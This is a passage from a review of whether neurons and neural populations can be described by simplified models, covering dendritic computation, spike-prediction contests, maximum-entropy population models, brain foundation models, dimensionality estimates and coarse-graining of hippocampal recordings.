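Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*, compared layer 2/3 cells from humans and mice. They stimulated a dendrite with increasing strength and recorded at the soma. They counted an NMDA spike if the response jumped steeply to a large size and the jump disappeared when they blocked NMDA receptors. With electrical stimulation, 11 of 15 mouse cells produced one, but only 2 of 8 human cells did. When they applied glutamate, the transmitter that opens these receptors, 3 of 9 human cells produced one.

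In their simulations, the difference came mainly from dendrite thickness. The basal dendrites averaged 1.34 micrometres across in the human cell model and 0.72 in the mouse model. By Rall's 3/2 rule, a human branch with the same membrane properties would need about 2.5 times as much current to reach the voltage at which NMDA receptors open fully. The simulated gap between the species narrowed towards the branch tips.

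Yoon reached a different conclusion with a more precise method and a larger sample, 172 cells from 22 patients. Yoon used a laser to release glutamate at up to 35 chosen synapses on one branch, then compared the response at the soma with the sum of the responses to each synapse alone. Human dendrites of every type could produce a response larger than that sum. Yoon also argues that the thickness explanation depends on the simulation's assumptions.

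The two studies used different criteria. Yoon looked for a response larger than the sum of the responses to individual inputs, together with a calcium signal in the branch. Testa-Silva and colleagues required a jump that was both steep and large at the soma, so a branch could meet Yoon's criteria but not theirs. It seems fairly safe to say that human dendrites can amplify clustered input. It is less certain whether they need more input than mouse dendrites, because the direct comparison used eight human cells. The mix of patients could also shift the result, since Yoon found higher thresholds in cells from people with epilepsy than in cells from people with tumours.

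Amplification in a branch often had little effect on the cell's output. In the cells Yoon studied, even 35 synapses active together on an apical branch far from the cell body often failed to make the cell fire.

These results bear on the higher complexity of simulated human cells, which Aizenbud and colleagues traced partly to the properties of human synapses.

### A logic task for one cell

In *Demonstration that sublinear dendrites enable linearly non-separable computations*, Cazé, Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues (2024) tested a related task on real inhibitory neurons from the cerebellum. Adrien, in *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected*, describes the task's four inputs as shapes and colours. The cell should fire when a shape arrives with a colour.

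To see why a perceptron fails, call the weights of the two shapes s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, those of the two colours c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, and the threshold θ. The cell must fire for two mixed pairs, so

s<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>1</sub> > θ and s<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> > θ,

which makes the four weights add up to more than 2θ. It must stay silent for two shapes or for two colours, so

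s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ and c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ,

which makes the same four weights add up to at most 2θ. No choice of weights satisfies both.

A dendrite can solve the problem if inputs for shape arrive on one branch and inputs for colour on another. Neighbouring synapses on a passive branch weaken each other, so two inputs on different branches have a larger combined effect at the soma than two on the same branch. The firing threshold can lie between the two responses. Cazé and colleagues released glutamate at chosen spots with a laser and found that scattered inputs were more likely than clustered ones to make the cells fire, and that individual cells could carry out the task.

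This mechanism doesn't need NMDA spikes or any active channels in the dendrite, so it may be available to many types of neuron. The experiment shows what a cell can do when researchers choose its inputs, in this case spots of glutamate that they assigned to represent shapes and colours. *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* notes that nobody knows whether single neurons solve this task in a living brain, or whether any brain region needs it solved.

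### What a point neuron would miss in firing

A point neuron model would probably have reproduced the spikes of the quiet cortical cells with little error, because no one saw local events trigger spikes and the branches mostly received similar input. The model would need an extra slow current to reproduce the long plateau after an air puff, but one such current per cell might be enough, since the plateau spread across the recorded branches.

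A point neuron model is more likely to fail when different input streams reach different parts of the cell. The auditory cells are the best example from an awake animal. For them, a model with two compartments, one for the apical dendrite and one for the soma, may be enough. It could represent the rule and the sound separately, with far fewer variables than a compartmental model with hundreds of segments. The CA3 results suggest that some cells need more than two compartments, at least while the animal is learning.

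There is also evidence from the hippocampus that dendritic spikes affect output. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* reviews work on place cells in hippocampal area CA1. When input from area CA3 combined with input from the entorhinal cortex, the resulting dendritic spikes raised the cells' firing rates at their preferred places. A point neuron could reproduce the higher rate, but would need some other mechanism to make the increase depend on the two inputs arriving together.

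### What it would miss in learning

Learning changes the strengths of synapses, and the signals that control those changes may be local even when the voltage is shared. Wong-Campos and colleagues note that calcium, which helps trigger the changes, spreads only about 2 micrometres through a dendrite in 100 milliseconds, while voltage spreads about 200. The opening of calcium channels also depends steeply on voltage, so a small voltage difference between branches can produce a large difference in calcium.

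Spikes also travel backwards from the soma into the dendrites, where they can signal to a synapse that the cell has fired. Wong-Campos and colleagues found that this signal depends on the cell's recent history. When they drove a cell to fire steadily, the first spike was about half the size of later ones when it reached the far dendrites. Spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after the start were 13% larger than the eventual steady level. The far dendrites therefore respond most when firing speeds up. This variation was mostly shared across branches, so a point neuron could approximate it with one extra variable that tracks recent spikes.

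Other learning signals may be harder to compress. Mesa describes unpublished simulations of rat cortex by Eilif Muller's team, in which synapses near the soma needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes to strengthen. Distant synapses could strengthen without any spike if enough of them were active together. A learning rule based only on spikes would leave those distant synapses unchanged. To include them, a modeller has to know which synapses share a branch and how active that branch is, which requires more computation.

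If distant dendrites take up a new pattern that the soma adopts later, as the CA3 recordings suggest, the soma's past activity is not enough to predict its future activity. A description that keeps only the soma is then not closed over the course of learning. Girardeau's objection limits this conclusion. If the dendrites inherit the pattern from other cells, a network of point neurons could still hold the missing information in those cells' activity. The soma-only description would then fail for a single cell but might be closed for the network.

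In the frontal cortex experiment, inhibiting the dendrites impaired relearning but spared what the mice already knew. This is the clearest behavioural evidence for treating firing and learning separately. It suggests that a point-neuron model with fixed connections could reproduce an established skill but model poorly how the animal acquires a new one.

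## Predicting real neurons' spikes with simple models

Researchers can also test a simple model against a living neuron by fitting the model to part of a recording and checking its predictions against the rest. In these tests, function means a single cell's spikes, or sometimes only whether the cell was active in a given time bin.

### Spike-prediction contests

In 2007 and 2008, Jolivet and colleagues ran a contest of this kind, described in *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (2008). An experimenter puts an electrode into the soma of a neuron in a brain slice and injects a current that fluctuates at random, much as the combined input from thousands of synapses would. Contestants fit a model to the current and voltage from part of the recording, then predict when the cell fired during the rest from the current alone.

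The score counts how many of the model's spikes fall within 2 milliseconds of a real one, and subtracts the number that would do so by luck:

Γ = (N<sub>match</sub> − N<sub>chance</sub>) / [½(N<sub>cell</sub> + N<sub>model</sub>) × (1 − 2νΔ)]

N<sub>cell</sub> and N<sub>model</sub> are the numbers of spikes the cell and the model fire, ν is the model's firing rate and Δ is 2 milliseconds. A perfect prediction scores 1 and random spikes score about 0. Suppose the cell and the model each fire 200 spikes in 20 seconds, and 150 of them match. Random spikes at that rate would match about 8 times, so Γ = 142 / (200 × 0.96) = 0.74.

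Even a perfect model couldn't always score 1, because a cell doesn't fire in exactly the same way each time it gets the same current. The organisers therefore divided the model's score by the score the cell's repeated responses got when compared with each other. If the cell in the example scores 0.85 against itself, the model's final score is 0.87.

The best entries were leaky integrate-and-fire models with a second variable for fatigue, recovery after a spike or a moving threshold. A larger contest followed in 2009. Gerstner and Naud (2009), in *How Good Are Neuron Models?*, present it as a way to compare the models that electrophysiologists tend to prefer, with ion channels and branching dendrites, with the simple ones that theorists like because they can analyse them. One of the winning models, by Kobayashi, Tsubo and Shinomoto, has a leaky voltage that never resets. Only its threshold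 responds to spikes:

θ(t) = ω + Σ<sub>k</sub> [α<sub>1</sub> e<sup>−(t − t<sub>k</sub>)/10</sup> + α<sub>2</sub> e<sup>−(t − t<sub>k</sub>)/200</sup>]

Here t<sub>k</sub> is the time of the k-th past spike in milliseconds. Each spike raises the threshold. One part of the increase fades over about 10 milliseconds and the other over about 200. The modeller fits only ω, α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> to each cell.

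In an earlier study of 24 layer 5 pyramidal cells from rats, Jolivet and colleagues (2006) predicted up to 75% of spikes to within 2 milliseconds with a model that also had a moving threshold. They got that result with strongly fluctuating currents. When the current is nearly constant, noise in the cell has more influence on when it fires, so the model predicts spike times less accurately and the cell's spike times vary more when the same current is repeated.

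*Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (Teeter et al., 2018) fitted models at five levels of complexity to 645 mouse neurons. The simplest was a plain leaky integrate-and-fire model, and the others added more realistic reset rules, currents that follow each spike, and a threshold that adapts to the voltage. The more complex models generally predicted the neurons' responses to new input currents better. The fitted parameters also distinguished genetically labelled groups of cells about as well as direct measurements of their electrical behaviour did.

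### Why these tests miss the dendrites

These results support the claim that a model with two or three variables, given the current arriving at the soma, predicts most of the spikes the cell would reproduce if it received the same current again. Adding the fatigue that a plain integrate-and-fire model lacks makes the model only slightly more complex.

In a living brain, though, the dendrites determine what current reaches the soma, and the electrode bypasses them. Suppose ten synapses on one branch trigger an NMDA spike, while the same ten synapses scattered over the tree do not. The soma receives a large current in the first case and a small one in the second. If an experimenter injects either current, a good point model will predict the right spikes. It would do equally well if dendrites only added up their inputs, so its success doesn't show whether they do more than that. Dendrites have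 some influence even in these experiments, because spikes travel back into them and can trigger currents that return to the soma, but the fitted model includes those currents in the after-effects of each spike.

An integrate-and-fire neuron poorly predicted the spikes of Beniaguev and colleagues' simulated layer 5 cell from its synaptic inputs. The results with injected current gave no reason to expect such poor predictions, and the way the model was fitted probably explains only part of them.

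### Predicting a neuron from its neighbours

A test that includes the dendrites has to start from the activity of other neurons. A 2025 study did this with recordings from the mouse hippocampus, mouse visual cortex and the worm *C. elegans*, using a method called maximum entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the recording into short time bins and mark each neuron as active or silent in each bin.
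2. Pick one neuron as the output. Count how often it is active, and how often it is active together with each of the chosen input neurons.
3. Of all the rules that give the output's probability of being active for each pattern of inputs, take the one that matches these counts and otherwise leaves the most uncertainty. It assumes nothing else about how inputs combine.
4. Calculate how much uncertainty about the output remains once the inputs are known.
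5. Repeat with more inputs, adding those that reduce the uncertainty most.

The rule in step 3 always has the same form,

P(active) = σ(b + Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>),

where x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if input i is active and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a probability. This is a point neuron with a soft threshold. Each active input multiplies the odds of firing by a fixed factor, whatever the other inputs are doing. With b = −5 and two weights of 3, the probability is 0.7% with no active input, 12% with one and 73% with both.

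In the hippocampus, 214 inputs (14% of the recorded population) explained over 90% of a neuron's entropy. The share of entropy explained was 91% in visual cortex and 62% in the worm. For neurons that are nearly always silent, this is a more demanding measure than accuracy. The typical hippocampal neuron was active in 1.27% of bins, so always guessing "silent" would be right 98.7% of the time but explain none of the entropy. That neuron's total entropy is about 0.1 bits per bin, so explaining 90% of it leaves about 0.01 bits unexplained.

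The fitted rules also predicted how often the output was active together with two or three inputs at once, although these frequencies weren't used in the fitting. Safaai and Sabatini (2026) report in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* that more than 99.8% of these predictions for the hippocampus were within experimental error.

There are reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong evidence that neurons just add up their inputs. Dehghani points out that the inputs are other recorded neurons, which need not have synapses onto the output neuron, so a weight describes a statistical relationship. The rule also uses the other neurons' activity in the same time bin, whereas closure requires predicting the future. To run the population forward, a modeller would need a rule that uses only past activity, and its accuracy might be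 quite different.

### Six inputs seen at three resolutions

Dehghani's main reply uses the imaginary cell described earlier, which has two branches with three inputs each. The cell fires with probability 0.06, plus 0.40 for each branch whose inputs are all on. Each input is on half the time, independently of the others.

The cell fires 16% of the time overall, which gives an entropy of 0.634 bits. Knowing all six inputs removes 0.157 bits of this. The rest is chance, since even a fully active cell fires only 86% of the time. A rule that gives each input a separate effect captures 55% of those 0.157 bits.

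Now suppose the observer sees only a count for each branch, which stops at 2. Two and three active inputs then look the same, although only three have any effect. Two inputs are on in three patterns and all three are on in one, so a branch with a count of 2 has a one-in-four chance of being fully active. On average it adds 0.10 to the probability of firing instead of 0.40. The cell now appears to fire with probability 0.06, 0.16 or 0.26, depending on whether neither, one or both branches have a count of 2. Each branch seems to add a fixed amount, so the observer can no longer see the interaction between inputs, and most of the information is lost.

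Finally, the observer sees only the average of the two counts, a single value at the soma.

| What the observer sees | Information available about firing (bits) | Share of it that additive effects explain | Share of total entropy that additive effects explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 0.157 | 55% | 13.6% |
| Two branches | 0.029 | 96% | 4.3% |
| One value at the soma | 0.024 | 100% | 3.7% |

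The 100% is automatic, because a single variable has nothing to interact with. (The lower shares given earlier for the branches and the soma, 81.3% and 98.9%, come from a stricter rule that forces the effect of a count of 2 to be twice that of a count of 1.)

However, the additive rule looks perfect only in the third column, and the 2025 study reported the quantity in the fourth, which falls as information is lost. Dehghani makes this point and also shows that if recorded neurons explain 90% of an output's entropy, no additional variable, including any voltage in the dendrites, can explain more than the remaining 10% for the same output under the same conditions. For the worm, 38% remains unexplained, so missing variables could explain much more.

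This limit is weak evidence about how the cell works. Suppose a neuron fires only when inputs A and B are both active, and a third recorded neuron, C, happens to be active under exactly the same conditions. An additive rule with one large weight on C would predict the neuron's output perfectly, even though the neuron is multiplying A and B. In a recording of more than a thousand connected neurons, there are many chances for a neuron like C to turn up.

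### Inputs that rarely occur together

The additive rule can also succeed because the recording contains few of the situations where it would fail. In the hippocampal recording, two independent neurons that are each active in 1.27% of bins would be active together in about 11 of the 70,338 bins. For three such neurons, the expected number is less than one. Correlated neurons are active together more often, but many combinations are still rare.

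Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron with eight inputs in four pairs. Each pair makes the cell more likely to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on (XOR). When both inputs in a pair were rarely on together (probability 0.005 per pair), the additive rule captured 91% of the information that the inputs carried about the output, and it predicted the joint activity of two, three and four inputs with the output almost perfectly. When all combinations were equally common, it captured almost none. The cell responded to its inputs in the same way in both cases, and only the frequency of the input combinations differed.

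A model can also predict well with the wrong timing. In another simulation, the output depended only on the previous time bin, but when an input's activity changed slowly enough, a rule that used only the current bin predicted the delayed relationships almost perfectly.

They then applied the idea to the real hippocampal data, using 776 groups of one output and three inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, and the chosen groups visited all eight often enough to estimate the probability of firing for each. Safaai and Sabatini held those probabilities fixed and changed only how much each combination counted:

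- With the frequencies in the recording, the additive rule captured a median of 75% of what the three inputs could explain.
- With the frequencies that independent inputs would have, it captured 68%.
- With all eight combinations weighted equally, it captured 46%.

The additive rule initially captured at least half of the explainable part in 674 of the groups, but in 324 of these it fell below half under equal weighting. Noise doesn't account for this, because none of 13,480 simulated groups with a truly additive response fell below half. A second test of additivity, which used no weighting, checked whether the effect of one input on the odds of firing depended on another input. It did in 673 of the 674 groups. For a group's most strongly interacting pair of inputs, the odds of firing with both active typically differed about 11-fold from what their separate effects predicted.

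These groups are not typical of the hippocampus, because Safaai and Sabatini chose data in which an additive rule could mislead. They say the results don't estimate how many neurons combine inputs nonlinearly. When they dropped part of that selection, an even larger share of the groups that first looked additive, 259 of 350, fell below half. In visual cortex, where they could test only two inputs at a time, the drop was smaller, from 60% to 51% for responses to natural images.

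Equal weighting is also a harsh test. The rarest combination in a typical hippocampal group occurred in 0.3% of bins but counted for 12.5% after reweighting, about 40 times as much. If a brain almost never produces a pattern of activity, getting the response to it wrong does little harm. The drop from 75% to 68% under the milder weighting is probably a better guide to what happens when conditions shift a little.

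The 2025 results don't show that neurons work by adding up their inputs. But coarse-graining requires only that the simple description keep giving the right output, whatever happens inside the cell. For a cell's activity in familiar conditions, over 90% is encouraging, though the rule uses simultaneous activity. The simple description is more likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, when the mix of input patterns changes. Noguchi and colleagues imaged dendrites in living mice and found that they differed most from the soma in those conditions, after the reward or the environment had changed.

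### Foundation models of the brain

The same problem arises on a much larger scale with foundation models of the brain, large artificial networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of mouse visual cortex from Stanford. Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained it on brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies, and it predicts how neurons will respond to images it was not trained on. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced a model of human brain responses to complex stimuli, which Meta released in March 2026.

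In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether such models will help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it also requires modelling the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. They hope that brain models, like language models, will keep improving with more data.

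The case for digital twins is mostly practical. A researcher can run unlimited experiments on a twin, then take the most interesting ones to the animal. Every unit in the twin can also be observed, which isn't possible in a brain. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, which covers a set of talks, Mineault proposes using such models to generate hypotheses about perception, cognition and behaviour, and Tolias adds that researchers can study the twin's internals with the tools used to interpret AI systems.

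Sceptics generally don't dispute the predictions. *Building on models* accepts that AI models can predict the outcome of new experiments, but argues that a mechanistic explanation needs a model that also respects the brain's anatomy and physiology at several levels. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, ask whether the success of these models will lead to understanding the brain. Their answer, in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), is that scientists first need to understand how the models work. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that although AI models were not built to explain the brain, researchers can get closer to explaining it by altering and evolving them, as biologists do with model organisms.

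Good prediction doesn't show that a model has found the right level of description either. Researchers set the level of the output when they choose the data. A model trained on the responses of single neurons predicts single neurons, and one trained on brain scans predicts averages over very many cells. The model's internal steps need not correspond to anything in the brain. Two very different networks, one nearly 2,000 times the size of the other, reproduced the simulated layer 5 cell's behavior about equally well. Someone who had seen only the larger one would have badly overestimated how many variables are needed to model the cell.

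The success of these models is still some evidence for a coarse description. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that they predict well because populations of neurons produce collective patterns that look alike across individuals and across different samples of cells. If so, those patterns might be describable with far fewer variables than a foundation model has, but showing this requires finding the variables.

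Dehghani proposes a more direct test of whether a level is adequate. Experimenters would keep the output the same and measure how much adding finer variables improves the prediction. They would then change the conditions, for example by inhibiting one branch, moving clustered inputs apart or altering their timing, and check whether the coarse description still predicts the output. A point model that passed would be adequate for those conditions, even if it worked nothing like the cell internally. For single neurons, the main obstacle is data. Safaai and Sabatini say that measuring how much of a neuron's activity comes from interactions between its inputs will take large-scale simultaneous recordings of the neuron and all the cells that feed it.

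## How many dimensions large recordings of the brain contain

If neurons produce collective patterns, a modeller could track the patterns instead of the cells. The dimension of a population's activity is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it to a stated accuracy. Published values run from about six to many thousands. Some of that range comes from differences between brain areas and tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers measure dimension.

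### Measuring dimension

The usual tool for counting dimensions is principal components analysis. A recording of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers at each moment, which can be plotted as a point in a space with 1,000 axes. Over time the points form a cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then repeatedly finds the most spread-out direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each direction is a principal component, which is a pattern of weights across the neurons. The variance λ along it measures how much of the activity it accounts for. The components are the eigenvectors of the neurons' covariance matrix, and the variances are its eigenvalues.

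Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. They mostly rise and fall together, so one pattern, the first principal component, captures 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. The second component captures the remaining 0.2.

To get a dimension from the variances, one can count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the total, such as 80%. The participation ratio avoids choosing a share:

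D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none. For the two neurons it is 1.2.

These measures can differ greatly. If the variances of 1,000 components fall off as 1/n, so that the tenth is a tenth of the first, the participation ratio is about 34, but it takes 224 components to reach 80% of the variance and 473 to reach 90%. With a million components that follow the same rule, the participation ratio is only about 126, while reaching 80% of the variance takes about 56,000 components.

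Two populations can also have the same participation ratio but spread their variance differently across components. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, give the example of one population with variances of 7, 7 and 1 and another with variances of 9, 3 and 3. Both have a participation ratio of 2.27, but two components capture 93% of the variance in the first population and 80% in the second.

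### Few dimensions in simple tasks

From the early 2000s, researchers who recorded dozens to hundreds of neurons at once found that a few components explained most of the activity. *Dimensionality* (Perich, 2026) lists examples ranging from the locust's sense of smell to the premotor and prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Studies of motor cortex commonly used the task of reaching from one point to another.

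A task with few conditions limits how many dimensions a researcher can find. If a monkey makes eight different reaches and the researcher averages each neuron's activity into one number per reach, the data are eight points, which span at most seven dimensions however many neurons are recorded. Tracking activity over time adds points, but neighbouring moments resemble each other, so it adds fewer dimensions than one might expect. Perich reports that motor cortex shows more dimensions when animals make a wide variety of movements, and expects the early estimates to prove too low in general.

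Stimuli can also reduce the dimension of neural activity. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded from the taste cortex of alert rats. The dimension grew in proportion to the number of neurons they included, and it grew faster between trials than while the rats were tasting something. Both the task and the number of cells had limited the estimate.

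The early results are still what one would expect if the brain solved simple tasks with a few collective variables, as low-rank networks do. But they can't show how many variables the same circuit uses outside those tasks.

### Visual cortex and the dispute over the tail

In 2019, a team reported recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice as they viewed 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. To separate the variance caused by the images from noise, the researchers found the principal components from the first showing, then measured how well the activity along each component matched between the two showings. Random fluctuations differ from one showing to the next, so they average out in this comparison. In simulations where the true variances were known, this method recovered them correctly, while ordinary principal components analysis overestimated the largest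 ones.

The variance of the nth component of the neural activity fell roughly as 1/n. Natural images have a similar pattern, but the neural pattern persisted when the researchers altered the images to remove theirs. It also held when they combined pairs of recordings into populations of about 20,000 cells. Later components responded to finer features of the images.

The team proved that if the variances fell much more slowly, tiny changes in an image would dominate the activity, and two nearly identical pictures would produce very different responses. A decline of about 1/n therefore gives the population nearly as many dimensions as it can have while still responding smoothly.

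*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the earlier estimate of this distribution's tail. Thousands of small variances are hard to estimate when a recording has more neurons than trials, so the study developed statistical tools for that case. It found that two exponents fit mouse visual cortex better than one, and that the variances of later components shrink faster than the earlier analysis had suggested.

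A modest change in how quickly the variances of the small components fall can greatly change the estimated dimension. Suppose the variances of 1,000 components fall as 1/n. The participation ratio is then 34, and 224 components are needed for 80% of the variance. If the variances instead fall as 1/n<sup>1.5</sup> after the tenth component, these numbers drop to 14 and 31. The exponents are only an illustration, but they show why researchers can agree about the large components and still disagree several-fold about dimension.

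The newer analysis addresses the weakest point of the older one, so the 1/n tail is probably too heavy for responses to images. In the newer analysis, models of visual cortex also predicted the large components more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons, which is a practical reason to prefer those components.

Small components of the activity may still be useful to the animal. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* analyses recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice that watched striped patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. The information about whether the tilt was above or below 45 degrees kept growing as the analysis included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Describing the activity by a few averages would lose much of that information. The mice watched passively, though, so the recordings don't show that a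 mouse could use the information.

### A million neurons

The largest recordings come from Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex while the animals moved as they liked. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half of the variance. The rest was spread over more and more dimensions as the researchers included more neurons.

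According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions had no link to the animals' movements or to what they sensed. These thousands of dimensions were spread across the cortex, on time scales from minutes to less than a second. Vaziri says nobody knows what they are for but that they are "definitely a signal that is distinct from noise", and suggests they may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation.

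Researchers can test for noise by splitting the neurons into two groups. *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* describes one such method, shared variance component analysis. It works as follows:

1. Divide the neurons into two sets in a checkerboard pattern, so that light from one cell is less likely to contaminate its partner in the other set.
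2. Use part of the recording to find pairs of patterns, one in each set, that rise and fall together.
3. Measure how strongly each pair still varies together in the rest of the recording.
4. Repeat with the timing of the two sets scrambled, and keep a dimension only if it exceeds the scrambled average by four standard deviations.

Noise confined to one neuron fails this test, because the other set doesn't share it. But a disturbance that reaches both sets, such as a slight movement of the tissue, could pass, as could shared fluctuations that the brain doesn't use. A pattern that passes is therefore reproducible across cells, but it may not carry a computation.

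Other groups report that dimension levels off. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed electrode recordings of 125 to 520 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice facing a blank screen. They used an exact formula for the participation ratio of N neurons:

D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here v is the spread of the neurons' variances, m is the average covariance between two neurons, and s is the spread of those covariances, each divided by the average variance. If, for illustration, v = 1, m = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the dimension is 58 for 275 neurons, 83 for 1,000 and 97 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 99. With no covariances, the dimension for 10,000 neurons would be 5,000. Correlations too weak to notice in most pairs therefore limit the dimension of the whole population, and the limit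 depends mostly on their spread rather than their average.

Dahmen and colleagues estimated from their recordings that the participation ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons. They checked the method on imaging of up to 10,000 cells in mouse frontal cortex, where predictions from random samples of 275 cells agreed well with the dimension measured in the larger groups. Wang and colleagues also found an upper limit in larval zebrafish, using about 2,000 imaged spots per fish, each probably covering several neurons.

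These findings need not conflict with those of Manley and colleagues. The participation ratio depends mainly on the large components, so thousands of tiny ones barely change it, as in the example with a million components. A count of all components distinguishable from noise weights tiny and large ones equally, and larger recordings make more of the tiny ones detectable. A modeller may need about a hundred variables to capture the bulk of the activity, but at least thousands to capture every reproducible pattern.

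### Merging the most correlated cells

Besides counting components, researchers can coarse-grain a recording by adapting the renormalization group, which physicists use to replace blocks of spins with single spins. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) did this in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, using 1,485 neurons they imaged in the hippocampus of a mouse as it ran along a virtual track.

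Physicists group neighbouring spins, but neurons connect over distances as large as the whole imaged area, so Meshulam and colleagues grouped cells by correlation instead of distance. They added together the activity of the two most correlated cells, then paired the remaining cells in the same way until every cell had a partner. They repeated the procedure on the pairs, which gave clusters of 4, 8, 16 and eventually 256 neurons. About a fifth of the cells paired with their nearest neighbour in the first round, but clusters of 16 cells were almost as scattered as random groups.

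In a longer companion paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), the variance of a cluster's summed activity grew as K<sup>1.4</sup>, where K is the number of neurons in the cluster. For a cluster of 256 neurons, the measured exponent implies a variance about 2,350 times that of one neuron, compared with 256 times if the neurons were independent and 65,536 times if they were identical.

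The probability that a whole cluster of K cells is silent followed exp(−aK<sup>0.87</sup>). If each cell is silent 98% of the time, this formula gives an 8% chance that all the cells in a cluster of 256 are silent, compared with 0.6% if the cells were independent. Among clusters that weren't silent, the distribution of activity barely changed over a hundredfold range of cluster sizes, and it did not approach the bell curve that adding up weakly correlated cells would produce. Larger clusters fluctuated more slowly, but only by a factor of about two over the whole range.

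The exponents agreed across three mice, even though each mouse has different neurons. In physics, a fixed distribution and power laws like these are signs of a system near a critical point. Meshulam and colleagues suggest that a simpler theory of such networks may be possible. After several rounds of merging, nearly every cluster responded to a particular place on the track, although fewer than half of the individual cells did. When the researchers simulated independent cells with the same place preferences, the power laws did not appear.

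In *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) found a more ordinary explanation. They simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons. Ten hidden inputs, which might stand for arousal or head position, drifted at random and drove every neuron with different strengths. Half the neurons also responded to the animal's place on the track. They put this activity through the same merging procedure.

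| Exponent | Mouse hippocampus | Unconnected neurons with hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a cluster's activity | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 1.37 ± 0.01 |
| Probability of silence | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Decline of variances within a cluster | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Slowing of fluctuations | 0.16 ± 0.02 (about 0.22 across three recordings) | 0.27 ± 0.01 |

The match was close and held over a broad range of settings, but it required at least five hidden inputs and broke down when fewer than half of the cells received them. Place preferences alone produced no scaling, as Meshulam and colleagues had found. So the power laws are weak evidence that the hippocampus is near a critical point, or even that its neurons interact.

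This reply is compatible with coarse-graining. The ten hidden inputs in the simulation evolve independently of the neurons, so those inputs and the animal's position predict the population's future as well as anything could. The simulated system therefore has a simple closed description, but the merging procedure doesn't find it because its clusters are sums of cells' activity rather than the inputs that drive the cells.

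Hidden inputs may not account for every kind of scaling. Wang and colleagues found that the variances of randomly chosen groups of zebrafish cells, plotted against relative rank, fell on nearly the same curve whatever the size of the group. A recent hidden-variable model that reproduces other signs of criticality did not reproduce this pattern. Wang and colleagues reproduced it by placing neurons in an abstract space where correlations decrease slowly with distance.

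### Keeping the direction of time

Merging correlated cells may destroy information about the order in which things happen. Yu, Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility*, choose groups that preserve this order as far as possible. A process is irreversible if a film of it played backwards would look different. If J<sub>ij</sub> is the rate of jumps from state i to state j, they measure irreversibility as

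σ = ½ Σ (J<sub>ij</sub> − J<sub>ji</sub>) ln(J<sub>ij</sub> / J<sub>ji</sub>)

A pair of states contributes nothing to σ when jumps between them are equally common in both directions. Merging states never increases σ, but how much σ falls depends heavily on which states are merged. Suppose four states form a ring, with three clockwise jumps for every anticlockwise one. Each of the four links contributes 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, so σ is 8.8. Merging two neighbours leaves a ring of three states and reduces σ to 6.6. Merging two opposite states reduces σ to zero, because jumps into and out of the merged state are then equally common along each link. Yu and colleagues' algorithm tries every pair, merges the one that reduces σ the least, and repeats.

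They applied the algorithm to a recording of 1,485 hippocampal neurons, again from a mouse on a virtual track. The state at any moment was the neuron that had fired most recently, and a jump from i to j meant that neuron j fired about three seconds after neuron i. They chose three seconds because it gave the largest irreversibility, but other delays gave similar results. The algorithm preserved much more irreversibility than merging neurons randomly or by correlation.

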